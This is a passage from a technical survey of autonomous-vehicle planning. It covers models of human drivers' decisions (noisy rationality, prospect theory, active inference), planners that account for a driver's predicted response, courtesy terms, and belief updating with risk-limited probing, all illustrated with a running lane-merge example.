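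Inferring levels also takes a lot of computation, because the method divides the road into a grid of 250,000 states and must solve for the best long-run behaviour at every level. It keeps each driver at one level throughout, although Tian and colleagues noticed that drivers sometimes seem to compete briefly for dominance at the start of a merge.

Li and colleagues use fixed levels instead. The driver changing lanes reasons at level 2 and expects the other driver to reason at level 1, partly because people seldom reason at level 3. They add a reward for making one's own intentions clear and another for finding out what the other driver wants. A pure follower would have no reason to find this out, because a follower already knows the other's plan. On recordings from American highways, the model with these rewards cut prediction error for mandatory lane changes by up to 20% compared with a version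 without communication. In one case it correctly predicted that a driver would slow before changing lanes, whereas the simpler version predicted that the driver would stay in lane and accelerate.

### When many options are nearly the same

Luce's axiom distorts predictions when some options are nearly identical. Suppose a driver can make room for the merging car by braking or by changing lanes, and likes both equally. Noisy rationality gives each a probability of 50%. If the planner considers nine slightly different ways of braking, the probability of a lane change falls to 10%, although nothing about the driver or the road has changed. A planner that samples possible trajectories constantly has this problem, because its prediction depends on how many samples happen to fall in each group of similar trajectories.

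Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction, LESS, which divides each trajectory's weight by the number of similar trajectories around it:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a trajectory, and s is a similarity score that is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features differ more. Nine near-identical ways of braking then count as roughly one, so the probability of the lane change returns to about 50%.

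One experiment compared LESS with noisy rationality by asking people to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A second group of 37 people saw two more routes on the right. Noisy rationality predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%. The result clearly favours LESS, though choosing between lines on a screen is quite different from driving.

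LESS needs a similarity measure, a setting for how close two trajectories must be to count as similar (which an algorithm can choose from the samples), and a comparison of every sampled trajectory with every other. A thousand samples require about half a million comparisons per prediction. The benefit may also shrink as samples accumulate. Bobu and colleagues inferred people's preferences from demonstrations with a robot arm, and in one task LESS gave steadier answers than noisy rationality with 100 or fewer sampled trajectories, but not with 300 or more. For a merge in which the driver can only choose how hard to brake, a planner can get most of the benefit by spacing its samples evenly.

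### Choosing under risk

A noisily rational driver may make mistakes but favours the option with the higher expected reward. The model can therefore never predict that most people will choose the worse option. The closest it can come is setting β to zero, which makes both options equally likely.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people to imagine that they were returning a rental car when a traffic light turned yellow. Stopping meant a fine for lateness, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most people chose to stop when the chance of a red light was 95%, which was the better choice. Most also chose to stop when the chance was 5%, even though accelerating was better on average in that case.

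Their alternative comes from *prospect theory*, an account of how people misjudge risks. It changes the reward in two ways before applying the exponential formula. Losses count more or less heavily than gains of the same size, and large amounts count for less than their face value. Probabilities are also distorted, by

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.6, a 5% chance counts as about 13%, which helps explain why people stop for a light that will probably stay yellow. The distortion could also matter in a merge, since a driver may brake hard for a car that has only a small chance of moving over.

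On a logarithmic measure of mismatch, where lower is better, the risk-sensitive model scored −5.7 and noisy rationality −3.3. All of the advantage came from the 5% case. But Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the same answers the models were meant to reproduce, and the risk-sensitive model has five extra parameters. The experiment shows that noisy rationality cannot represent this behaviour, but leaves open whether prospect theory would predict a new driver's choices. When the two options differed widely in value, people chose the better one 93% of the time, so risk seems to matter mainly when the options are close in value.

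A later experiment gives some evidence that the difference matters in practice. Ten people stacked cups alongside a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed four times in five, so it averaged 21. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. They finished sooner when the arm used the risk-sensitive model, because the arm reached less often for the cup they wanted.

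The planner would have to know the driver's possible outcomes and their probabilities. The yellow-light survey stated these, but they are not given on a real road. The main experiments also involved single decisions, not sequences of them. When an engineer sets the weights by hand, a driver's fear of an unlikely collision is indistinguishable from a heavier collision weight in any one situation. The two differ only when the probability of a collision changes, so an engineer without data across different probabilities probably gains little from having five more parameters to guess.

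### Noticing late

All these models let the driver reconsider instantly. Real drivers need time to see that something has changed, decide that it matters and move a foot. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, modeled this process in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. *Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to keep its observations unsurprising, where the observations it prefers count as unsurprising. The driver's preferences in this model are close to the usual reward features. For example, taking the logarithm of a bell-curve preference for a certain speed gives the squared speed penalty. The theory also gives the driver a motive to seek information, but removing that motive made almost no difference in the paper's tests.

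The important change is that the driver keeps to the current plan until enough has gone wrong with it. Every 0.2 seconds, the model calculates how far the expected future falls short of the preferred one and adds the shortfall to a running total. The driver makes a new plan only when the total crosses a threshold. The driver also cannot detect small changes in the speed of a distant vehicle, and expects others to obey the rules until they visibly break them. In one simulation, the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. The driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 to decide to re-plan and 0.2 to move from one pedal to the other, 1.4 seconds in total.

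A delay like that would undermine the merge example. If the attentive driver slows by 4 m/s but starts 1.4 seconds late, the gap grows for only 0.6 of the two seconds. It grows by 2.4 m instead of 8 m and ends at 12.4 m instead of 18 m, which is less than the example assumed the distracted driver would leave. A merging car is often easier to anticipate than a sudden stop, so the delay may be shorter than 1.4 seconds, but it is certainly not zero.

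Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two emergencies, a vehicle ahead that brakes and an oncoming vehicle that swerves across. They then tested it, unchanged, on a third, in which a vehicle turns right into the driver's path without yielding. Its median reaction times in that test were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator, and it crashed in much the same situations. Without the running total, the modelled driver reacted far too fast and avoided collisions that people did not. Removing the expectation that others will obey the rules had a similar effect in the third emergency. Some human failures therefore come from reasonable habits of attention and trust, and a model of a driver who reacts instantly cannot reproduce them, whatever its reward weights.

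This realism requires a lot of tuning and computation. The model has 13 hand-tuned parameters and is sensitive to two of them: the rate at which surprise accumulates and the penalty for a collision. A full re-plan tries 1,000 candidate plans over 6 seconds, each against 75 possible futures for the other vehicle, and an automated car would have to repeat this for every move it considered. The modelled driver also assumes that the other vehicle will not react, so the model cannot capture how drivers adjust to each other during a merge.

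An engineer could borrow only the delay, which adds one parameter. But a fixed delay introduces its own error, because people respond faster in more urgent situations. Drivers may therefore take longer to respond to a car that edges over gently, as a courtesy, than to one that moves decisively.

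## Choosing the car's move against the predicted response

Given the driver's reward and a rule for how the driver chooses, a planner can predict the driver's response to any plan for the car. But there are infinitely many plans, each with its own response, and the planner has to find a good plan while the car is moving.

### One optimisation inside another

The planner that Sadigh and colleagues built in 2016 treats this as two nested problems. It repeats these steps for as long as the car is driving:

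1. Propose a plan for the car: a sequence of steering and acceleration commands over the planning horizon.
2. Hold that plan fixed and find the driver's best response to it.
3. Score the pair with the car's own reward, which can depend on what the driver does as well as on what the car does.
4. Adjust the plan slightly in the direction that raises the score and return to step 2, until the score stops improving.
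5. Carry out the first command only, observe where both vehicles are, and start again.

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation that describes the planner in detail, writes the two problems as

u_R* = arg max R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)), over the car's plans u_R

u_H*(x, u_R) = arg max R_H(x, u_R, u_H), over the driver's actions u_H

where R_R is the car's reward and R_H the driver's. The car controls its own wheel and pedals directly, and the driver's only through the driver's reactions.

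Step 2 makes the leader-follower assumption that the driver knows the car's whole plan. Sadigh began with a more believable driver, who guesses the rest of the plan from what the car has done so far, and then set the guess equal to the true plan. Sadigh argued that people can predict the car's plan well enough over a short horizon, but this argument gets weaker the further ahead the car plans.

### How the response shifts with the plan

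Step 4 is the difficult one. The planner could try many small changes to the plan and solve the driver's problem again for each, but that takes too long. Instead it computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each of the car's commands. By the chain rule,

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)·(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan while the driver's actions stay the same. The second, the influence term, is the effect of the driver's reaction to that change. A computer can differentiate R_R automatically, but ∂u_H*/∂u_R is harder to compute because u_H* is the output of an optimisation and has no explicit formula.

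*Implicit differentiation* gets around this. At the best response the driver's reward is at a peak, so its slope is zero:

∂R_H/∂u_H = 0 at u_H = u_H*(x, u_R)

This is true for every plan the car might choose, so the slope must stay at zero as the plan changes. A change in the plan affects the slope directly and also through the driver's response, and the two effects have to cancel:

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)·(∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

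Solving for the unknown part gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The last factor measures how much the car's move changes the slope of the driver's reward. The bracket measures how sharply that reward is peaked. The sharper the peak, the less a given change in slope shifts the driver's response. For a driver with two controls and five time steps, the bracket is a 10 × 10 matrix, which a computer inverts almost instantly. Sadigh passes the resulting gradient to L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that converges quickly because it estimates the curvature of the score from successive gradients.

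The formula requires a smooth reward and a driver who is not at a physical limit. A driver who is already braking as hard as possible cannot brake harder in response to the car, but the formula will still predict a response. The formula also describes only small shifts of a single peak in the driver's reward. If the reward has one peak for yielding and another for getting past, a tiny change in the car's plan can make the driver switch between them, which the gradient does not predict.

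A planner can avoid the inner optimisation if its driver model gives the driver's acceleration directly. *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2023) differentiates such a model to relate human actions explicitly to the car's controls. The IDM would work this way. With its standard values, a driver at 11.25 m/s brakes at 2.2 m/s² when a car cuts in 10 m ahead at the same speed, but only 0.9 m/s² if the car enters 1 m/s faster.

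### Planning the merge

So far the car in the merge example has always cut in 10 m ahead of the driver. Suppose it can now choose this distance, g, by speeding up alongside before it moves over. The driver still wants 20 m, so the reward becomes

R_H = −θv·u² − θc·(20 − g − 2u)²

The second derivative with respect to u is −2θv − 8θc, and the cross derivative with respect to u and g is −4θc. The formula then gives

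du*/dg = −2θc / (θv + 4θc)

which is −0.4 for the attentive driver and −0.14 for the distracted one. Each extra metre of initial gap therefore cuts the attentive driver's slowdown by 0.4 m/s and the distracted driver's by 0.14 m/s. The final gap is g + 2u*, so an extra metre at the start is worth less than a metre at the end:

| Driver model | Slowdown when g = 10 m | Final gap | Final gap gained per extra metre of g |
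|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 4 m/s | 18 m | 0.2 m |
| Distracted | 1.43 m/s | 12.9 m | 0.71 m |
| Moving obstacle | 0 | 10 m | 1 m |

A car that requires a final gap of 15 m will cut in at a gap of 10 m only if its planner assumes an attentive driver. The car must first gain 3 m if the planner assumes a distracted driver, or 5 m if it treats the driver as an obstacle. It can do this only if enough of its own lane is left.

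The driver's type may be uncertain. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the planner keeps a probability for each type of driver and uses these probabilities to weight the average of the gradients. Its distracted driver is a fitted driver model with the collision weights lowered by hand, much like the one in the merge example. Averaging is risky when the car has a firm requirement. If both types are equally likely, the expected final gap is 15.4 m, which meets the 15 m requirement, but half of all drivers would leave only 12.9 m. Such a requirement should hold for each type separately.

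### What the 2016 planner did with people

Sadigh's dissertation reports that the driver's weights came from demonstrations by one person, who drove in a simulator among automated cars on preset routes. The planner used these weights to predict how ten other people would drive. All ten had held a licence for at least two years, and they drove with a steering wheel and pedals while viewing the road from above.

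In the control condition, the car's reward covered only basics such as avoiding collisions and driving fast. In the experimental condition, it also included a term for getting the human to do something specific. For example, to make the car try to slow the human down, the reward included a penalty equal to the square of the human's speed.

| Desired effect | What the car did | Result |
|---|---|---|
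| Human slows down | Merged in front | Lower squared speed than in the control condition (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001) |
| Human moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Position shifted left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001) |
| Human crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | More people went first (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001) |

The optimiser found the reversing move without anyone programming it as a signal for the other driver to go first. Presumably it chose the move because the modelled driver's collision penalty shrinks when the car backs away, which makes crossing more attractive. Real people may well have read the move as a signal, which the modelled driver doesn't do, and in that case the planner got the right response for partly the wrong reason.

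Statistics this large leave little doubt that the car influenced people, but they measure how reliable the effects were rather than how big. Sadigh notes that the participants moved in the intended direction but did not exactly match the model's ideal driver. That is enough if the car only needs somebody to slow down, but if it needs a 20.5 m gap, it must also predict how much they will slow down.

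The study is also weaker evidence for modelling the response than it first appears. Dragan summarises it as a comparison with a car that treated people as obstacles, but in the dissertation's more detailed account, the two conditions differ in the car's objective. The results therefore show that a car can use a rough driver model to produce effects its objective specifies, but not how much such a model improves an ordinary merge.

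There is some evidence on the second point. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows a car that merges ahead of a driver when it predicts that the driver will brake, and merges behind when it treats the same driver as a moving obstacle. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that planning with the person's predicted response is more efficient than treating the person as an obstacle. In a later overview, Sadigh describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". The user study best supports the claim that the driving is more assertive, because it measured influence on people and not safety.

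### Short horizons and local optima

A gradient only shows which small changes would improve the current plan. Merging ahead of a driver and merging behind are separate local optima, with a collision in between, so a search that starts from a plan to merge behind will find the best way of merging behind. The usual remedy is to start from several different plans and keep the best result.

The other difficulty is the planning horizon, which planners of this kind often limit to a second or less to keep the computation manageable. The driver in the emergency-braking simulation described earlier needed 1.4 seconds to react. If the car plans only half a second ahead, its plan includes the penalty for starting a merge but ends before the driver has made room, so the merge never seems worthwhile.

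Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) by planning at two levels. The lower level is much like the 2016 planner and optimises detailed movements over half a second. The upper level plans 5 seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a much simpler description of the road. In the smaller version, this description consists of the distance between the vehicles, their relative speed and the car's position across the road, on a grid of about 74,000 situations.

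The upper level works backwards from the end of the 5 seconds. For each situation and each action open to the car, it computes how likely a noisily rational driver is to take each possible action, and from this the car's average reward. It records the best action and its value, then moves one step earlier and repeats the calculation, adding the values it has already found. After the last step, every situation has a value V, the total reward the car can expect from there. The lower level then maximises

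(reward over the next half second) + V(the situation at the end of it)

This lets a half-second plan account for the next 5 seconds. It also means that at the upper level, the driver sees and responds to the car's current action at each step, instead of knowing the whole plan in advance.

Fisac and colleagues compared the hierarchical planner with a short-horizon one on a simulated two-lane highway with a simulated human driver. The car's reward was higher when it was ahead of the human. When the car started ahead in the other lane, the short-horizon planner merged slowly and the hierarchical one quickly. When it started behind, the short-horizon planner got past the human but never merged. In the third test, both vehicles started in the same lane, and the short-horizon planner sped up, braked and stayed behind. The hierarchical planner completed the manoeuvre in both of these tests, though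 it briefly reached 39.94 m/s while overtaking, almost 5 m/s above its target speed.

Fisac and colleagues then tested whether a longer horizon would help the short-horizon planner. They extended it to 2 seconds and started each search from three different plans, which were full left, full right and straight ahead. This version was too slow to run in real time, and it still failed to overtake. When the human held a steady 24 m/s, the car braked abruptly and stayed behind, because at every step it predicted that the human would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second. They attribute the failure to the assumption that the driver knows the car's plan in advance. This is plausible, but the horizon was still 2 seconds rather than 5, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of a wrong assumption from that of a short horizon.

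The upper level requires a lot of computation. Letting the human change lanes as well triples the grid to about 227,000 situations, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Fisac and colleagues computed the values beforehand and stored them in a table, which the car can read quickly, but every kind of road layout would need its own table. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, reduce the computation in heavy traffic by having the car include only a limited number of nearby road users in the game. In simulated intersection crossings, this led to less unnecessary waiting than the more common approach of playing a separate game against each road user. Neither planner was tested with real drivers in these experiments. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020)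 argues that such a planner is usable on real roads only if its solutions resemble the way people drive.

### Counting on the driver to yield

An optimiser searches for the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly because the model is wrong about it. If the model overestimates how readily drivers make room, the search will tend to pick plans that depend on that mistake.

In the merge example, the predicted final gap for an attentive driver is 16 + 0.2g metres. Even if the car cuts in with no gap (g = 0), the model predicts that the driver will slow by 8 m/s and end up 16 m behind, so the plan meets the 15 m requirement. In traffic moving at 10 m/s, the driver would have to come almost to a halt before the vehicles touched. The quadratic reward allows this because it includes no braking limit or reaction time. An engineer should add both before letting a planner optimise against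 the reward.

The influence term makes the problem worse. Suppose the car has to make an effort to get more than 10 m ahead but would also like 20 m behind it afterwards, so it minimises

(g − 10)² + (20 − final gap)²

A planner that treats the attentive driver as an obstacle cuts in at 15 m. One that includes the influence term cuts in at 10.4 m, because it calculates that the driver will make up 0.8 m of every metre it gives up. A third planner recomputes the driver's response after each adjustment but leaves the influence term out of the gradient, so it does not assume the driver will compensate for its next adjustment. It settles at 11.7 m.

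Fisac and colleagues used this intermediate option in their main tests. When they put the influence term back, the car in the harder merge tried to move over before it had passed the human, and the two vehicles collided. In some other situations the term made no difference. Because it also takes a lot of computation, they concluded that it was better to leave it out for these manoeuvres. That seems a sensible default for a planner with hand-set weights, where the predicted response is least certain.

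Another safeguard is to assume a less predictable driver by lowering β. The hierarchical planner overtook the human when β was 1, but stayed behind when β was below 0.3 because the modeled human was more likely to do something that risked a collision. This safeguard makes the car timid again, which the driver model was meant to prevent.

Some of the aggression comes from the car's reward. When the hierarchical planner accounted for the human possibly changing lanes, it first closed in from behind to pressure the human to move over, which Fisac and colleagues call tailgating. In later experiments with the 2016 planner, Sadigh found that a reward that only traded safety against reaching a goal sometimes brought the car dangerously close to the human's vehicle and even caused collisions. Fisac and colleagues point out that solving the game does not by itself make a car aggressive, since a designer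 can include other people's comfort and safety in the reward.

### Adding courtesy to the car's reward

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* gives one way of doing this. It adds a penalty for the inconvenience that the car causes. In terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, the car minimises

C_R = C_self + λ·max(0, C_H − C_alt)

Here C_self is the car's own cost, C_H is the driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is what the driver's cost would have been in some fairer situation. The weight λ sets how much the driver's extra cost over C_alt counts in the car's choice. The car isn't rewarded for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative. It also isn't penalized for costs the driver would have had anyway, because that could make it too cautious.

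The paper considers three alternatives: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as before. In a simple merge they all lead to the same result, because the driver continues undisturbed in each case. They differ when a driver wants to turn right into the path of the car, which is coming from the left. If the car would otherwise carry on as before, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so even a courteous car goes first, but it yields under the other two alternatives.

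In the merge example, the undisturbed driver has a cost of zero. With the courtesy term (λ = 5) added to the planner that includes the influence term, the cut-in point moves from 10.4 m to 15.1 m, and the attentive driver slows by 2.0 m/s instead of 3.8 m/s. In the paper's simulations, the car also leaves a larger gap as λ rises, or merges behind the human driver if the human is going fast enough. With a very high λ and a third vehicle on the road, the car reverses to block that vehicle until the human has passed. The paper describes this behavior as possibly impractical.

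As mentioned earlier, a reward with the courtesy term reproduced recorded lane changes on a California interstate better than one without it. The test covered 53 lane changes not used for fitting, so the extra parameter alone doesn't explain the improvement. Trajectories generated with the courtesy term also left more room for the driver behind.

It is less clear that the term measures courtesy. Adding it also lowered the weight on speed from 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on smooth acceleration from 580 to 67,000. Some of the gentler merging may come from these changes. The recordings also show how people treat each other, so they cannot show how people would respond to a courteous car or what λ it should have. The paper leaves λ to the designer and notes that a car might reasonably be more courteous than a human driver.

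A courtesy term also inherits the errors of the driver model, because it uses the same weights to measure inconvenience. If the car cuts in 10 m ahead, the attentive driver's cost is 20 but the distracted driver's is only 7.1, even though the distracted driver ends up much closer to the car. The low weight on distance was chosen to predict a weak reaction, but in the courtesy term it implies that the driver minds the closeness less. An engineer who models distraction this way should use the low weight to predict the response and the attentive driver's weight to measure the inconvenience.

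## Updating the model for the driver at hand

So far, the planner's weights have described a typical driver or a range of drivers. Sadigh points out that every driver is different, and that the same driver is more aggressive or attentive at some times than at others. No weights chosen in advance can capture that, but the car can observe how the driver next to it is behaving and adjust.

### Weighing two candidates

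The planner keeps a short list of candidate weight settings and gives each a probability. When the driver does something, the planner multiplies each probability by how likely that action was under that candidate, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = b(θ)·P(u | θ) / Σ b(θ′)·P(u | θ′)

Here b(θ) is the probability of the weights θ before the driver's action u, and b′(θ) is the probability afterwards. The full set of probabilities is the planner's *belief*. P(u | θ) comes from the noisy rationality model.

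In the merge example, the car cuts in 10 m ahead. With β = 0.1, the attentive model predicts a slowdown of 4 m/s with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the distracted model predicts 1.43 m/s with a standard deviation of 1.89. The planner starts at 50/50, and the driver sheds 2 m/s. At that value the attentive bell curve has a height of 0.054 and the distracted one a height of 0.202, so the probability of "attentive" falls to 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.202) = 0.21. Other reactions would have led to other beliefs:

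| Observed slowdown | Probability of "attentive" |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.001 |
| 2 m/s | 0.21 |
| 2.7 m/s | 0.50 |
| 4 m/s | 0.83 |

A single reaction can thus move the belief a long way within seconds, sometimes too far. If the engineer had copied β = 1 from a published model, the same 2 m/s would have cut the probability of "attentive" to about six in a billion, because under that model an attentive driver almost never brakes so gently. The result also depends on the starting probabilities, so an engineer who thinks that 90% of drivers are attentive ends up with a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.21.

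The timing of updates can also cause errors. An attentive driver who needs 1.4 seconds to react will not have slowed after one second, so a planner that updates then will assign a probability near 1 to the driver being distracted. The likelihood therefore needs to include a reaction delay. A planner that updates several times a second may also count the same evidence repeatedly. If it treats the same gentle braking as five independent observations, the probability drops from 0.21 to 0.001.

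### Why watching teaches so little

If the car stays in its own lane and only watches, the driver in the merge example has no missing distance to make up, and the reward reduces to −θv·u² for both candidates. The two bell curves then coincide, so each action is as likely under one candidate as the other, and the belief stays at 50/50 however long the car watches. This is the same problem as with recordings from empty roads, but for a single driver.

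To learn anything, the car has to create a situation in which the candidates would behave differently. Sadigh and colleagues made this an explicit goal in their 2016 work on information gathering. They measured the planner's uncertainty by the *entropy* of its belief:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ)·log b(θ)

With logarithms to base 2, a 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit, a belief of 0.21 has 0.74 bits, and certainty has none. The car's reward at each step is the drop in entropy, H(b_t) − H(b_t+1). When the planner adds these up over a horizon of N steps, the terms in between cancel and leave

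H(b_0) − H(b_N)

The car's starting belief about the driver is fixed, so the car should choose the plan that gives its final belief the lowest expected entropy. To estimate that entropy, the planner predicts how the driver would respond to a plan under each candidate reward model, updates the belief for each response, and averages the entropies of the resulting beliefs.

In the merge example, starting from 50/50, the calculation gives:

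| The car's move | Slowdown if attentive / distracted | Expected information | Final gap if distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0 / 0 m/s | 0 bits | no merge |
| Moves over 15 m ahead | 2.0 / 0.71 m/s | 0.21 bits | 16.4 m |
| Moves over 10 m ahead | 4.0 / 1.43 m/s | 0.44 bits | 12.9 m |
| Moves over 5 m ahead | 6.0 / 2.14 m/s | 0.68 bits | 9.3 m |

These figures account for the variation in each type's reactions. Sadigh and colleagues simplify by assuming that each type responds perfectly, which slightly overstates how much the car will learn (0.49 bits instead of 0.44 at 10 m).

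The most informative move is also the most dangerous. Sadigh and colleagues therefore have the car maximise

H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) + λ·r_goal

where r_goal is the car's ordinary reward, including its penalty for collisions, and λ sets how much that counts against information. They chose λ by experiment.

### Testing the probes on people

They tried this with a driver model fitted to simulator demonstrations and with the distracted version mentioned earlier, whose collision weight was lowered by hand rather than fitted to recordings of distracted people. The planner produced a probing action for each of three scenarios. The car nudged into the driver's lane on a highway, braked when the driver was behind it in the same lane, and inched forward at an intersection. In the passive version, the car kept to its lane, drove straight on or stayed put, and updated its belief from whatever the driver did.

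In simulation, probing always gave a more accurate belief about the driver's type, while passive estimation sometimes settled on the wrong one. This is not surprising, because the simulated drivers were the planner's own two models. In a harder test, a user study, eight people aged 21 to 26 with at least two years of driving experience drove in a 2D simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They were to watch the road and avoid collisions in the attentive runs, and they played a game on a mobile phone in the distracted runs. Each person drove in all four combinations of attentive or distracted driving and probing or passive estimation.

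On average, the planner assigned "attentive" a probability of .66 when people were attentive and .34 when they were distracted (p < .0001). These averages combine the probing and passive runs, so the results for probing alone were better. When probing, the planner assigned "attentive" a higher probability for attentive people and a lower one for distracted people than it did when estimating passively, and both differences were significant.

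When the car probed drivers by nudging in or braking, attentive drivers left more room, and at the intersection they tended to slow down rather than cross. Distracted drivers did this much less. When the car only watched, the two groups drove almost alike. The car also adjusted its probes as it learned. With distracted drivers, it returned to its lane, braked less, or stopped and even backed up at the intersection.

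One weight, lowered by hand, was enough to tell two groups of real people apart, which is encouraging for an engineer without recordings. But the groups were about as different as the experimenters could make them, and most drivers are neither concentrating on an experiment nor playing a game. The study also measured only the car's belief about the driver, not the driving that followed from it. However, the abstract of *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that probing improves efficiency as well as estimation.

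Sadigh and colleagues list several limits. Every driver type needs its own reward model, which may be hard to obtain and may be wrong. They did not test whether people accept being probed. They also assume that a driver's style stays fixed, although it may drift, and the probe itself may change it. For example, a defensive driver may become more aggressive when a car keeps nudging into the lane. In that case the planner learns how the driver behaves when provoked rather than how they usually behave.

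A simple remedy for part of this problem is to have the planner assume that the driver may switch type between observations, say with a probability of 5%. This accounts for drift, but not for changes that the car causes. Suppose the probability of "attentive" has dropped to 0.001, and the driver then looks up from the phone and slows by 4 m/s. The probability of "attentive" rises to only 0.005 if the planner assumes fixed types, but to 0.20 if it allows for switching.

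### How much probing is worth it

An entropy reward gives the car credit for gaining information, whether or not it is useful. Suppose the car in the merge example needs a final gap of 15 m and has plenty of its own lane left. It can speed up and cut in 13 m ahead, which works for both types of driver. Finding out the driver's type would not help the car, but the entropy term would still favour a probe.

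In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu and Fisac (2022) object to hand-weighted probing terms because they are hard to tune and can perform inconsistently. Their planner omits these terms and looks ahead through a tree of possible futures. In each branch, it predicts what it will have observed, how its belief will have changed and how it will drive as a result. A probe scores well only if it improves the branches that follow, on average. In an ideal solution, the car therefore probes exactly as much as helps its driving.

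The exact calculation can be done only for the simplest problems, so Hu and Fisac approximate it. In one of their trees, the car updates its belief for two steps and then plans four more without further learning. They model the driver as a mixture of focused and distracted, with a preference for either the left or the right lane, and the update allows these hidden traits to change over time. They demonstrated the method in simulated driving. It seems better in principle than the entropy method, but it requires a tree of possible futures instead of one extra term, and the size of that tree limits how far ahead the car can plan for learning.

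### Probing within a risk limit

Neither method limits how much danger a probe may involve. Two planners from 2026 add a limit based on *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. In the merge example with a 50/50 belief, cutting in 10 m ahead leaves an average final gap of 15.4 m. But in the worst 5% of cases the average gap is only about 6 m, and a CVaR limit would rule out the plan if 6 m were too close.

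In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) give the car two levels of belief about a human driver. The first is about the driver's intent (aggressive, neutral or cooperative), and the second is about how the driver carries it out, since a driver can yield by slowing gradually or by braking suddenly. The car updates both using Bayes' rule. An engineer can specify the behavior patterns from expert knowledge or from clusters of recorded driving. The car favors moves that it expects to reduce the entropy of these beliefs, as long as the conditional value at risk (CVaR) stays within a fixed limit.

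In 500 simulated merges, this planner succeeded in 96% and took 2.0 seconds on average. A planner that probed for information without a risk limit succeeded in 82% and took 6.8 seconds. At intersections without signals, the success rates were 94% and 78%. But the simulated drivers reacted to probes deterministically, which makes a probe far more informative than it would be with real people. The new planner also failed in some dense, fast traffic, where the car had few chances to probe and sometimes misjudged aggressive drivers and crashed.

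A fixed limit ignores how well the car knows the driver. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, tie the two together. They describe the driver by one unknown number, estimate it with a variance P, and define *clarity* as 1/(1 + P), which approaches 1 as the estimate sharpens. The car pays a penalty of λ·(1 − clarity), so it has a reason to probe while it is unsure and loses that reason as it learns. The safety margin it needs in the worst 5% of cases is

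h_safe + κ·P

where κ sets how much extra margin each unit of variance requires. A car that knows little about the driver therefore has to keep further away, even while it probes.

The penalty also limits how much the car gives up to probe the driver. If clarity never falls during a plan, the penalty stays between zero and its current value, so the car sacrifices at most λ·(1 − clarity) of its other goals for information, apart from solver error. The further result, that the car will drive nearly as well as one that knows the driver, assumes that the estimate is as accurate as its variance indicates. This is a strong assumption when an engineer has guessed the driver model.

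In simulation, the planner succeeded in 94.6% of merges and collided in 1.2%. Its closest rival, which also learns about drivers as it goes, succeeded in 92.6% and collided in 1.4%. With 500 runs each, that is six collisions against seven, so the comparison says next to nothing about safety. The more useful test removed parts of the planner, over 2,880 runs:

| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
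|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts its best estimate | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Fixed risk margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probing, margin does not adapt | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Probing with adaptive margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

Probing made the car quicker and more successful but less safe. The adaptive margin recovered most of the lost safety, though the version with a fixed margin was still the safest. Wang and colleagues assume that the driver's trait stays fixed and simulate only two vehicles at a time. The safety limit is also soft, so the planner can violate it by accepting a penalty. Each plan took 0.32 seconds to compute in the merge and 0.65 at the intersection, longer than the simulation's 0.1-second time step.

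### One number for selfishness

A planner also has to decide which trait to estimate. Attention is one choice. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, chose *social value orientation* (SVO), a measure from psychology of how much people care about their own outcome compared with someone else's. They write it as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ · (reward to self) + sin φ · (reward to other)

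At 0° the driver is selfish, at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other's reward counts. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss. In the earlier table of a merging car and a driver, the driver lost 1 point by yielding and the car gained 3, while both got 0 if the driver held speed and the car waited. Yielding is therefore worth 3·sin φ − cos φ to a driver with angle φ, which is positive above about 18°, so the 45° driver lets the car in while the selfish driver holds speed.

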